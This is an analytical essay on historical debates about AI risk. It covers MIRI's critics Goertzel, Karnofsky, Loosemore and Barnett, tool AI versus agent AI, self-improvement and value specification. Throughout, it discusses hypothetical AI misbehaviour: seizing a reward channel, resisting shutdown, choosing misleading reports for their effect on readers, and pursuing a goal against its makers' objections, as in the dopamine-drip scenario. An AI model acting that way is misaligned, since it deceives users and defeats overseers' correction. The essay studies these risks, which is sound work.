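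Two people who co-wrote the paper work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In a note on its site (METR 2026), they called the calibration very loose and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Others expect friction to limit any speed-up. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* forecasts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds waste and repetition. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article on recursive self-improvement, quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, on "data and compute bottlenecks".

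Cunningham and colleagues made this kind of bottleneck precise. If training a model takes two steps of equal cost and AI makes one of them practically free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling, however good AI becomes at that step. Growth therefore speeds up only temporarily. They also expect a self-sustaining acceleration to come sooner in tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. That would be narrower than the event Yudkowsky described, but it could still matter a great deal if it improved AI developers' own main tool.

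### The route AI took

Hanson was closer than Yudkowsky on how AI would progress. No small project has overtaken the rest of the world within days. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments, which fits Hanson's view that progress comes through many small discoveries. The systems also learned from vast amounts of human writing and code, so they started with much of the accumulated culture that Hanson and Chollet thought a lone machine would lack.

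Hanson did not foresee the technology, however. One of his longest posts in the debate was about emulations, which are working computer copies of scanned human brains, and nobody has yet made one of a person. Another, "I Heart Cyc", was named after a project whose staff enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, an approach that general learning methods later overtook. Yudkowsky was closer to right in putting more weight on the learning process than on the content it accumulates. He also took seriously the idea of AI doing AI research when there was hardly any evidence for it, and the leading companies now try to measure it.

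Yudkowsky has since conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, scaled and generalised much faster and earlier in the 2010s than his argument to Hanson had implied. He takes this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than his forecasts. Systems also became very capable without first rewriting themselves, the step his 2008 case mostly relied on. His strong prediction now concerns AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and he is less sure what happens below it. The gradual progress so far doesn't refute this prediction, which is more cautious than the scenario as Hanson described it, where the machine starts out cheap and not very able. Whether such progress makes alignment easier is a separate dispute, which Clara Collier and MIRI took up in 2025.

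Hanson's general advice, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, was, with most problems, to wait until they appear in substantial form before planning for them, unless someone can make the case for an exception. AI has now begun to contribute to AI research, which by his own rule is a reason to give direct evidence about that contribution more weight than the three old jumps in growth. Cunningham and colleagues took this direct approach, using the economic theory of growth that Hanson recommended and a version of the return curves that Yudkowsky had asked for. They still have almost no evidence on the most important number, which is how much extra research effort each gain in capability brings. They think companies could help measure it by publishing how much they spend on AI labour in research and by running controlled trials of what a more capable model adds.

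## Ben Goertzel and Holden Karnofsky ask MIRI to state and support its argument, 2010 to 2017

Two early critics of MIRI, Ben Goertzel and Holden Karnofsky, knew it too well to be dismissed as uninformed. Goertzel, an AI researcher, had held the title of Director of Research there. In 2008 MIRI and his company Novamente jointly funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. He was still an adviser to MIRI in October 2010, when he published an essay against what he called its "Scary Idea". Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, approached MIRI as someone who advises donors. He questioned one of its supporters at length in 2011, a year before he published his critique. Both agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they wanted to know why MIRI thought disaster was likely and why it thought its research was the remedy.

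### The argument Goertzel had to write for himself

The Scary Idea is that building advanced AI without a design proven safe in advance will very probably end the human race. In the essay, which the emerging-technologies think tank IEET also published, Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this idea. He therefore put together an argument from conversations and scattered posts, with four premises.

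- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift into having little respect for them.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel called this a hard takeoff.
- A hard takeoff will very probably end badly for people unless it starts from an AI that its makers have proven friendly.

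Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He denied that human values are fragile, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no firm view on how a takeoff would end, which he thought would depend on features of the AI that researchers had yet to discover by experimenting with early systems.

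His reply on fragility is the weakest of these. Human values have changed a great deal, but the people who held them all had the same kind of brain and the same basic needs. MIRI was worried about a machine that lacks some ordinary human motive, like the aliens who never get bored, and the variety of human cultures is little evidence about how such a machine would behave. His expectation of a gradual path has held up well so far.

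Goertzel also doubted the proposed remedy, which was to prove mathematically that an AI would be friendly. He argued that a proof about a program applies to a physical machine only if certain assumptions about physics hold, and physicists revise their theories. He added that nobody knew how to define "friendly" precisely enough to use it in a theorem. He suspected that any very intelligent system running on affordable hardware would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its goals while it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

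Yudkowsky thought this kind of criticism misdescribed his plan. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he wrote that a proof would only show that an AI's goal stayed the same while the AI modified itself, and that most of the safety had to come from choosing the right thing to prove. This correction is fair, but he added that with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed". That claim repeats the Scary Idea, and he gave no argument for it there.

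Goertzel instead proposed building simple general systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, studying how they think and behave, and developing a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over people and stop dangerous technologies. Much of this plan is ordinary scientific practice, but it assumes that people could still choose to pause once they had learnt enough. Yet near the end of the same essay, Goertzel wrote that the human race "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress".

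### Muehlhauser's concession

Luke Muehlhauser, who joined MIRI in September 2011 and soon became its executive director, discussed the essay with Goertzel in writing from January to March 2012. Much of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) concerns whether probability theory is the right standard for all reasoning. They then turned to orthogonality. Goertzel imagined a machine whose only goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He called the goal stupid and out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser answered that it was not stupid by any definition of intelligence either of them had offered, and that he didn't know what harmony with the cosmos meant.

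Goertzel then made a better argument. Working out every action from an explicit goal takes a great deal of computation, so a real intelligent system will probably rely in part on processes that don't refer to its goal. Such a system might drift away from some goals and towards others as it interacted with the world. The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what is logically possible, while Goertzel was talking about what engineers could build. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his view, but said that MIRI had none for the opposite view either, even though it paid people to think about such questions.

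He was less careful about instrumental convergence. He thought Omohundro's drives would appear only among separate AIs competing for resources. But a robot with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to stay switched on even if it is the only machine in the world.

Goertzel was most annoyed by a pattern in his conversations with people connected with MIRI. In 2010 Anna Salamon of MIRI spoke to a class he was teaching at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. He asked why, and she answered that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He pointed out that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build an AI with a roughly human architecture and friendly-looking goals, and then raise it carefully. She replied that there was still some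 risk, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had had much the same argument with five other people connected with MIRI.

The two claims in that conversation call for very different actions. Some risk of extinction is a good reason to be careful and to pay for safety research, but evidence of it doesn't support the demand that Goertzel stop work. Near-certainty of extinction would. Commenters on his blog had made that demand, and one of them compared his project to the Holocaust.

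Goertzel therefore asked MIRI to do one of three things in public: give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was a shared intuition with no rigorous argument behind it. Muehlhauser came close to admitting this. He said that the idea was a common view at MIRI and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He said he had the same complaint and promised to write up the arguments for whatever he still believed after formalising them.

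He also offered a paper he and Salamon had written. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* claims a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that an intelligence explosion would quite probably follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. Goertzel agreed with nearly all of it, but complained that the last claim was so hedged that it was almost obvious, and that the paper did not defend what MIRI's staff had told him by email and in person.

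One LessWrong reader thought it strange to call the argument unwritten, and set it out in a few sentences below the dialogue. So the argument was easy enough to state. Goertzel had written out a similar list of claims in 2010, but he lacked a reason to believe them.

### Karnofsky on staking everything on a theory

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, published in May 2012, combined three objections to MIRI's view of AI with a list of doubts about MIRI as an organisation. It was so long that LessWrong readers split it into separate posts. In the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he asked readers to suppose that MIRI had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that its goal was friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked the argument. Karnofsky thought there was still a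 more than 90% chance that switching the machine on would end as badly as an unfriendly AI would.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this, but he borrowed a comparison from Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers publish proofs that a system is secure and later discover a mistake in the proof or a gap in their formal definition of security. Karnofsky also worried that the programmers might correctly formalise values that turn out to be catastrophic, or that the AI might have a good goal but a false picture of the world, which would show only after it had changed a great deal. These worries rested on his general belief that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

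Unusually, this objection accepts MIRI's premises about human values and irreversible failure, and uses them to argue against MIRI's own plan. Muehlhauser agreed that friendly AI was hard but replied that not trying was worse. That is a good answer only if there is no safer approach, so he treated this objection as depending on Karnofsky's next one, about tools.

Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that all those sane, intelligent people would miss something. The brain is complicated, he wrote, but it has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, so what people want must be finitely complicated too. He said he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong. But Karnofsky had objected that the plan left no room for wrong guesses without a penalty. Karnofsky gave little support for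 his figure of 90%, as Yudkowsky noticed, but Yudkowsky's reply did not refute his reason for pessimism. MIRI's leaders have since become pessimistic about alignment too.

### Google Maps as a model for superintelligence

Karnofsky's own proposal stands in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He described two kinds of program that begin with the same calculation. Each has a fixed body of data *D* and a quantity *P* to maximise, and each works out

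*A*\* = the action *A* for which *P*(*A*, *D*) is largest.

An agent then carries out *A*\*. A tool only shows the user *A*\*, its likely effects and some other high-scoring actions.

Google Maps is Karnofsky's example of a tool. Suppose three routes to an airport take 24, 27 and 31 minutes. The program scores the routes and shows the 24-minute one first, and a driver who dislikes motorways can ask for another. The scores don't depend on whether the driver obeys, so the program has no reason to deceive anyone. An agent would use the same scores to drive the car. Karnofsky believed that whenever programmers write the calculation as a separate step, they can follow it with instructions to display the results instead of instructions to act on them. He thought nearly all software could already run this way, so people should expect the same of general AI. A sufficiently capable tool might even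 help people design a safe agent, which would make MIRI's earlier theory unnecessary.

He distinguished a tool from an "oracle", which LessWrong writers usually imagined as an AI that has its own goals and is kept confined while people question it. A tool, as he defined it, has no goals, so it doesn't need to be confined.

Karnofsky had heard three replies and answered each. The first was that general AI would have to rewrite itself and would thereby become an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of improvements and then stop. The second was that the machine would do something dangerous to gather data. He answered that it would take its data as given and could tell the user what other data would be useful. The third and hardest was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain an advantage over rivals. Karnofsky said that such a person would be ignoring obvious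 dangers and would be unlikely to apply MIRI's theory, so the world would need security measures more than the theory.

He complained that MIRI's writings assumed the point at issue. Omohundro's 2008 paper, which people often recommended to him, defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world. This is a gap in the usual case for instrumental convergence. The chess robot resists being switched off because Omohundro assumed that it was trying to win. Showing that a program that only suggests moves would also resist requires a separate argument.

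### Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, which GiveWell (2011) published, Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a few lines of code. The program goes through every possible action, predicts and scores the outcome, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky objected that no program can go through every possible action. Even Google Maps does not check every route. A computer can calculate the result of any move on a Rubik's Cube exactly, yet researchers needed fifteen years to prove that some position takes at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to find a program that solves every position in twenty or fewer. A machine that plans in the real world would have to settle for a plan that is good enough. Which plan it found would depend on how it searched as well as on *P*, so people could not assume that they would get what *P* seemed to specify.

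His better point was that people might not be able to evaluate the plans a machine displays. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might recommend a pawn move, but its reasons would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a machine proposed a protein that cures cancer, people might have no way to check that the protein folds as the machine predicts. Requiring plans that people can understand would mean that the machine has to predict what people will think when they read its report, and choose the report partly for its effect on them.

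A LessWrong reader, Viliam_Bur, gave an example of what might follow. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the prediction came true. Programmers could instead score reports by how good the outcome is, but then the machine may say false things when doing so leads people to act in ways it counts as good. If a report depends on what readers will do with it, reporting is a way of acting on the world.

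This answers Karnofsky's argument, which depended on the display being a simple and neutral step. It doesn't show that tools are as dangerous as agents, and Yudkowsky said in a comment that he did not mean to deny a difference in safety. He also argued that building a safe tool would take the same experts as building a safe agent, just as someone who optimises orange sales could do the same for bananas. That is a reason to employ MIRI's researchers, but it doesn't settle which kind of machine they should build. Finally, he listed about a dozen well-known thinkers who had never proposed tool AI, which is a fair answer to the charge that MIRI had been negligent in not discussing it.

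Yudkowsky denied, almost in passing, that most software works like Google Maps. A car doesn't ask its driver before changing the fuel mix, and a trading program trades shares too fast for anyone to approve each order. Programmers leave people out when human approval is more trouble than it is worth.

### Tool AI after chat assistants became agents

Karnofsky's picture fitted the first widely used chat assistants quite well. They answered a question with text and stopped, and their developers found many of their faults by trying them out. Companies then connected the same kind of model to web browsers, files and other programs, and let it take many steps without approval. One commenter had replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that tools can be used to build agents. Another, a system administrator, said he routinely did this by writing a script to answer a question, then letting it act by itself once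 its answers were reliable.

Language models are easy to turn from assistants into agents because commands to a computer are also text. A short program can run the commands a model writes and feed the results back to it. People can still separate calculating from acting, as Karnofsky hoped, by not running the output. But that separation is in the surrounding software, where any customer can remove it, so it depends more on what people choose to do with a model than on how the model works.

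Karnofsky partly foresaw this. He expected people to give tools more freedom gradually, dropping some human checks once experience showed that this was safe. But his answer to the argument about rivalry considered only reckless programmers. It left out ordinary companies that want agents because agents are useful, and that also want them to be safe. These companies would clearly have a use for a theory of how to make agents safe. Muehlhauser raised the problem of incentives at the time, noting that if six careful teams build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent.

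The idea of a neutral display has held up less well. In a chat assistant, the same trained network produces both the answer and the explanation, and developers train it partly on ratings from people, who may prefer an explanation that sounds right to one that is right. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry that a system might choose its reports for their effect on the reader. But he and Karnofsky both assumed a planner with an explicit formula for what it maximised, and present systems have no such formula that anyone can read.

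So tool AI was a poor prediction of where developers would stop, though it remains a reasonable safety measure. For example, an assistant that must ask before deleting a file lets its user refuse, provided the user understands the question.

### A scenario with too many details

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that MIRI's concern depended on a particular and unlikely sequence of events. Specialised programs were already overtaking people in one field after another, and he suggested they might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He had told Tallinn that some of MIRI's work was like designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He also doubted that "intelligent" and "friendly" were separate properties in practice. IBM's engineers judged the quiz program Watson by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would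 give, so making it smarter and making it do what people wanted were the same job. He put the chance that MIRI's distinction would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at over 90%.

Muehlhauser replied that the case did not depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks but would not necessarily do what people liked, and that research should start because it could improve the odds. MIRI wanted a team of experts to follow AI's development and adjust their plans accordingly. This makes MIRI's mission much harder to refute because it commits MIRI to less. It is also a different claim from the Scary Idea, and Goertzel would have found the change familiar.

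Karnofsky was mostly right about the value of early theory, because the systems that arrived don't resemble the ones MIRI was theorising about. But he was too confident that intelligence and friendliness would go together. Training a chat assistant on people's ratings does tend to make it both more useful and better behaved, much as he expected. However, a system that can plan well and also misleads its users is intelligent without being friendly, and AI companies now employ people to look for such systems.

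In a comment under the critique, Muehlhauser said that Karnofsky's objections were generally either correct, especially about how MIRI had been run, or mistaken but not yet clearly answered in MIRI's writing. He put the objection about tools in the second group. In his full reply he agreed that MIRI's arguments were often vague, and he quoted a writer who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson and had ended up with very little. He blamed a shortage of money and time. As late as 2012, then, MIRI's own director thought that much of the argument still needed writing down, which counts against the complaint that critics ignored it.

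### What the agent foundations papers were for

Karnofsky had also asked what MIRI's research was good for. From the early 2010s, this research was mainly mathematics, known as agent foundations. Its purpose was to describe an ideal reasoner precisely enough to predict its behavior before anyone built something like it.

AIXI, a mathematical specification of an agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, shows why MIRI thought this was necessary. With unlimited computing power, AIXI considers every program that might be producing what it observes, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Yudkowsky pointed out that it would try to seize control of its reward channel. It also does not model itself as part of the world it observes, so it might drop an anvil on its own head.

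Karnofsky suggested a safer way to use AIXI. A program would compute the best plan and print it. People would ask questions about the plan and adjust the program until the plan looked safe, then carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky answered that the programs inside AIXI predict only its sensory input. One might represent the world as atoms and another as giant moving paperclips, and nobody could work out a plan's real effects from such a mixture. People could have AIXI maximise any feature of its sensory input, but not anything in the outside world.

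He illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, where a small pattern called a glider travels across the grid. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knew how to specify a machine that makes gliders, rather than one that makes its sensors report gliders, without fixing in advance how the machine represents the grid. This was the most precise point in the exchange, and it showed that a tool that reports its plans needs a representation of the world that people can understand.

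A further problem arises when a program rewrites itself. Suppose that it will replace itself with a new version only if it can prove that the new version's actions are safe, and that the new version acts on whatever it can prove. The old version then has to establish, for every statement *S*,

if my rules prove *S*, then *S* is true.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem states that if a sufficiently strong system can prove "if my rules prove *S*, then *S*", it can prove *S* itself. A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove any statement, including "0 = 1", and its proofs would be worthless. A program can safely trust a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation has to be weaker than the last, which is no use to a machine that is supposed to improve. A 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar dealt with reasoning of this sort in HOL, a formal logic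 that computers can use to check proofs.

MIRI also worked on uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, which assumes that the reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. No real machine can do this. For example, a machine that hasn't had time to calculate a distant digit of pi should assign a probability of one in ten to that digit being a 7. MIRI wanted general rules for assigning such probabilities.

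In a 2013 conversation about strategy (Open Philanthropy, 2013), MIRI's side gave further reasons for putting technical work first: nobody else was going to start it, people would learn some facts about the danger only by trying to solve the problem, and hard mathematics attracted the smartest people. None of these reasons shows that the mathematics would apply to the AI systems that companies eventually built.

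### Twelve reviewers and three grants

Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate, so in 2016 it arranged reviews of five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. It published the reviews of three of them in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Four of the funder's technical advisers and eight outside experts took part. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, for example, got one external review and two internal ones.

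The judgement was mostly unfavourable. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the advisers thought that agent foundations had limited potential to reduce the risk compared with other research. They agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if, within twenty years, deep learning produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy was also unimpressed by the technical quality of the papers.

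Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem early, might improve its research, and could increase the number of people working on the subject. MIRI (2016) announced the money as its largest grant so far, with a strong chance of renewal. The announcement did not suggest that the funder had "strong reservations".

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded to MIRI's work. He attached an account of MIRI's methods that Yudkowsky had written before the reviews came in, along with some predictions of his own. MIRI's staff later complained that Open Philanthropy had left out the one paper they had written for academic readers. Including it might have improved the verdict on quality, but it would have done little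 to resolve the doubt about whether agent foundations would help with deep learning.

The reviewers' twenty-year forecast runs until 2036, so it is not yet settled. However, the leading systems of 2026 are products of deep learning, and MIRI has turned from mathematics to asking governments for a delay. MIRI says it did so because alignment research won't succeed in time, which is compatible with what the reviewers thought.

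In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3,750,000 over three years. That was $1,250,000 a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the first grant had been small because it was unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had trouble judging the technical quality of the work. When it added $2,652,500 over two years in 2019, it described the basic arguments for and against as similar to those in its earlier write-ups. The increase in funding is therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy came to accept MIRI's research programme, and even weaker evidence that it came to accept the Scary Idea.

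In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of risks from advanced AI, which were by then one of Open Philanthropy's main areas of work. He had been wrong to expect that the question would probably prove irrelevant, but his doubts about MIRI's approach to it reappeared in the review that year.

Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said that people no longer need to be conceptual theorists or policy specialists to contribute to the field, because there is useful, concrete work for people with almost any skill. Much of that work is testing how existing AI systems behave. This is closer to what Goertzel proposed in 2010 than to what MIRI was doing then, although Goertzel expected the testing to start with artificial toddlers.

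## Richard Loosemore, Matthew Barnett and the objection that a smart AI would understand what we meant

Karnofsky had doubted that a machine could be very intelligent without also doing what people wanted. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, went further and argued that MIRI's best-known scenarios contradict themselves. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore 2014) is named after an imaginary AI that is told by its makers to make people happy and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Gary Marcus had used the example in the New Yorker. MIRI's own introduction to the intelligence explosion had a similar one, in which a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarked that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this.

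### A machine that knows it makes mistakes

His argument runs as follows.

1. An AI that nobody can stop must understand the world very well, including its own workings.
2. It will therefore know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its knowledge will need revising and its probabilities may be off. Updates to its software may have unexpected effects, and limited computing power forces it to cut its searches short.
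3. When it announces the drip, its makers tell it that the plan is a perfect example of such an error.
4. The scenario continues only if the AI answers, in effect, "I don't care."
5. To answer like that, it must treat its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
6. The doctrine contradicts what the AI knows about itself, so a system built on it is incoherent.

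Loosemore expected such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it, which would make even the worst design safe. He had also argued in earlier online discussions that an AI so confused about one instruction would be confused about much else, and would never have become powerful.

Loosemore blamed the scenarios on a picture of AI he called Canonical Logical AI, in which each symbol stands for something in the world, rules combine the symbols into statements, and a separate component ranks possible states of the world and seeks the best one. He preferred "swarm relaxation" systems, in which many simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The goals of such a system would be spread throughout it, so no single badly written line could ruin them. He counted people as swarm systems, so by his count about seven billion of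 these worked at a human level and no logical AI did.

The count is a fair criticism of anyone who claimed to know exactly how a logical AI would behave. It is less reassuring about swarm systems, because people often understand an objection and carry on anyway.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

The best-known reply, a LessWrong essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, came out in September 2013, before the paper, and answered Loosemore's earlier comments. Its title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", became a slogan. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand its makers' wishes, perhaps better than they did themselves. But he argued that a system's understanding of what people want is separate from the standard it uses to choose between plans, so improving the first doesn't change the second.

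This reply denies Loosemore's fifth step. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong comment on the paper, explains that Yudkowsky expects the AI to listen to the protests and update its beliefs. It would understand that its programmers now think its goal was a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had built it to want what they want. Another reader suggested that "goal infallibility" was a better name for the scenario, since the AI can doubt any of its beliefs but has nothing to check its goal against. Loosemore answered that the slogan was the claim he had already shown to be incoherent, and that repeating it was no defence. He had shown that "my conclusions are always right" conflicts with "I make mistakes", but "my makers hate this plan" and "this plan scores highest" can both be true.

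Ordinary software already behaves this way. A reader who worked on numerical optimisation recalled that the mathematician George Dantzig once had a computer design him a weight-loss diet, and it called for 500 gallons of vinegar. The program had correctly solved the problem as Dantzig wrote it down, and no harm came of it because a person read the diet before anyone followed it.

An example in MIRI's 2017 research agenda is especially awkward for Loosemore because it concerns humans, his seven billion swarm systems. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but are unmoved by its purpose. The comparison is limited, however, because AI developers can reward a system for caring about their purpose, while natural selection never rewarded anyone for caring about its own.

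Bensinger also asked why programmers couldn't simply tell an AI to become friendly once it was smart enough to know what the word meant. He answered that they would have to write the instruction into an early version that didn't yet understand it. They would therefore need to supply some stand-in for friendliness, and the later superintelligence would pursue the stand-in. This argument assumes that programmers must fix the goal before the machine can understand ordinary language.

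### One example with two functions

A small example shows how much each side can claim. Suppose an AI compares three plans and has two separate functions. *H* is the pleasure it expects from a plan. *A* is its always accurate prediction of how likely its makers are to approve. Approval may depend on when somebody asks, so the table gives *A* twice. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | *H*: expected pleasure | *A*: approval if asked before | *A*: approval if asked afterwards |
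|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine drip for everyone | 100 | 1% | 99% |
| Better treatment for depression | 60 | 90% | 90% |
| No action | 40 | 50% | 50% |

Bensinger's argument holds for an AI that simply picks the plan with the highest *H*. This AI chooses the drip even though it predicts that its makers would object, because the program doesn't use that prediction to rank plans. A better *A* would only help it foresee their resistance. Nor would the AI repair itself, though Loosemore expected it to. A new version that respected approval would choose the treatment and score 60 instead of 100, so the repair would be a mistake by the AI's own standard.

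Loosemore's argument holds for an AI whose real objective is to do what its makers want, and which uses *H* only as a first guess at what they want. For this AI, a protest is evidence that the guess was wrong, so ignoring the protest would be bad reasoning, as he says.

He also proposed a "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with its makers' stated intentions. In the example, the AI might pick the highest *H* among plans with at least 80% approval. If the rule requires approval beforehand, the AI chooses the treatment, but if it requires approval afterwards, the drip passes easily because people on it are in no condition to object. Yudkowsky had raised this problem in 2011, when he wrote that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. That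 is a good answer if the rule requires approval beforehand, but Yudkowsky's point was that somebody has to write the rule, and it is easy to mistake a failing version for a working one.

So the two arguments mostly concern different machines. It would be fair for MIRI to say that Loosemore had not refuted its scenario, and for him to reply that nobody had to build the design it depended on and that his own preferred design has no separate *H* and *A* to inspect.

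### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Language models made the question practical. GPT-4, released in 2023, usually did what its users meant, and people began to ask whether MIRI should become more hopeful. Barnett, who in 2025 co-wrote a broader critique of the case for doom with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, thought it should. He opened *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) by saying that he did not accuse MIRI of thinking AIs would fail to understand human values, and he asked readers to remember this if they remembered nothing else.

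His claim was about what MIRI called value identification, the problem of obtaining an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones and that people can use. In the example above, this would be an *A* that programmers can read and connect to other software. An AI that understood human values perfectly might still lie about them or stay silent, and then its makers would have no such function. GPT-4, however, answers when asked. Barnett thought that developers would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. That would not make any AI care about the answers, but he thought that MIRI had once treated both identifying values and making an AI care about them as hard, and that the first now looked much easier.

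Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all that detail had to get into the AI's preferences, which was harder than getting it into its predictions. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise, and the first lines of his post confirm this, so Yudkowsky had defended a position that Barnett was not attacking.

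Another reader summarized the dispute in terms Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. MIRI holds that human values are so detailed that nobody will get an AI to care about them by luck, while Barnett holds that a very short instruction can now point to them, because a program can ask GPT what is good. A defender of MIRI replied that "phone a random number and ask whoever answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others objected that a stranger is slow to reach and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes it. The defender was right that advice is useless if the machine ignores it, but implicitly conceded that good advice is now available, which was most of Barnett's point.

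### What the old texts asked for

Much of this dispute is about what MIRI wrote before 2018, which readers can check. MIRI's writing from that period supports each side on a different question.

The most disputed text is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified event happens. Its owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so he shows it her photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each condition he adds leaves another way for the wish to go wrong, and Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

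In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note complaining that people were citing the essay as proof that he once thought superintelligences would struggle to predict human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI, and that the essay is about how much information human values contain. The text supports him, since the device has no understanding to test and the only safe genie in the essay is one that shares its owner's criteria, which depends on what the genie cares about. But Barnett used the essay to make a narrower point. Yudkowsky writes in it that the judgements a wish has to capture have a finite description, and Barnett inferred that an ordinary person's judgement was the standard to meet. That is a reasonable reading, though the essay does not discuss how hard it would be to extract those judgements from a brain or a library.

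The later texts support Barnett more. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk he used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for fictional AI, and the first difficulty he listed was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the result properly to the part of the machine that acts on it, and he plainly considered both unfinished.

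Other passages support MIRI. The abstract of the same 2016 paper warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. The 2017 agenda makes the same point with its example about contraceptives. It also says that writing out human intentions by hand is implausible, if not impossible, and proposes that machines learn them from data. So when Barnett concluded that the complexity of value mainly shows that AIs must learn values, he agreed with what MIRI had recommended six years earlier.

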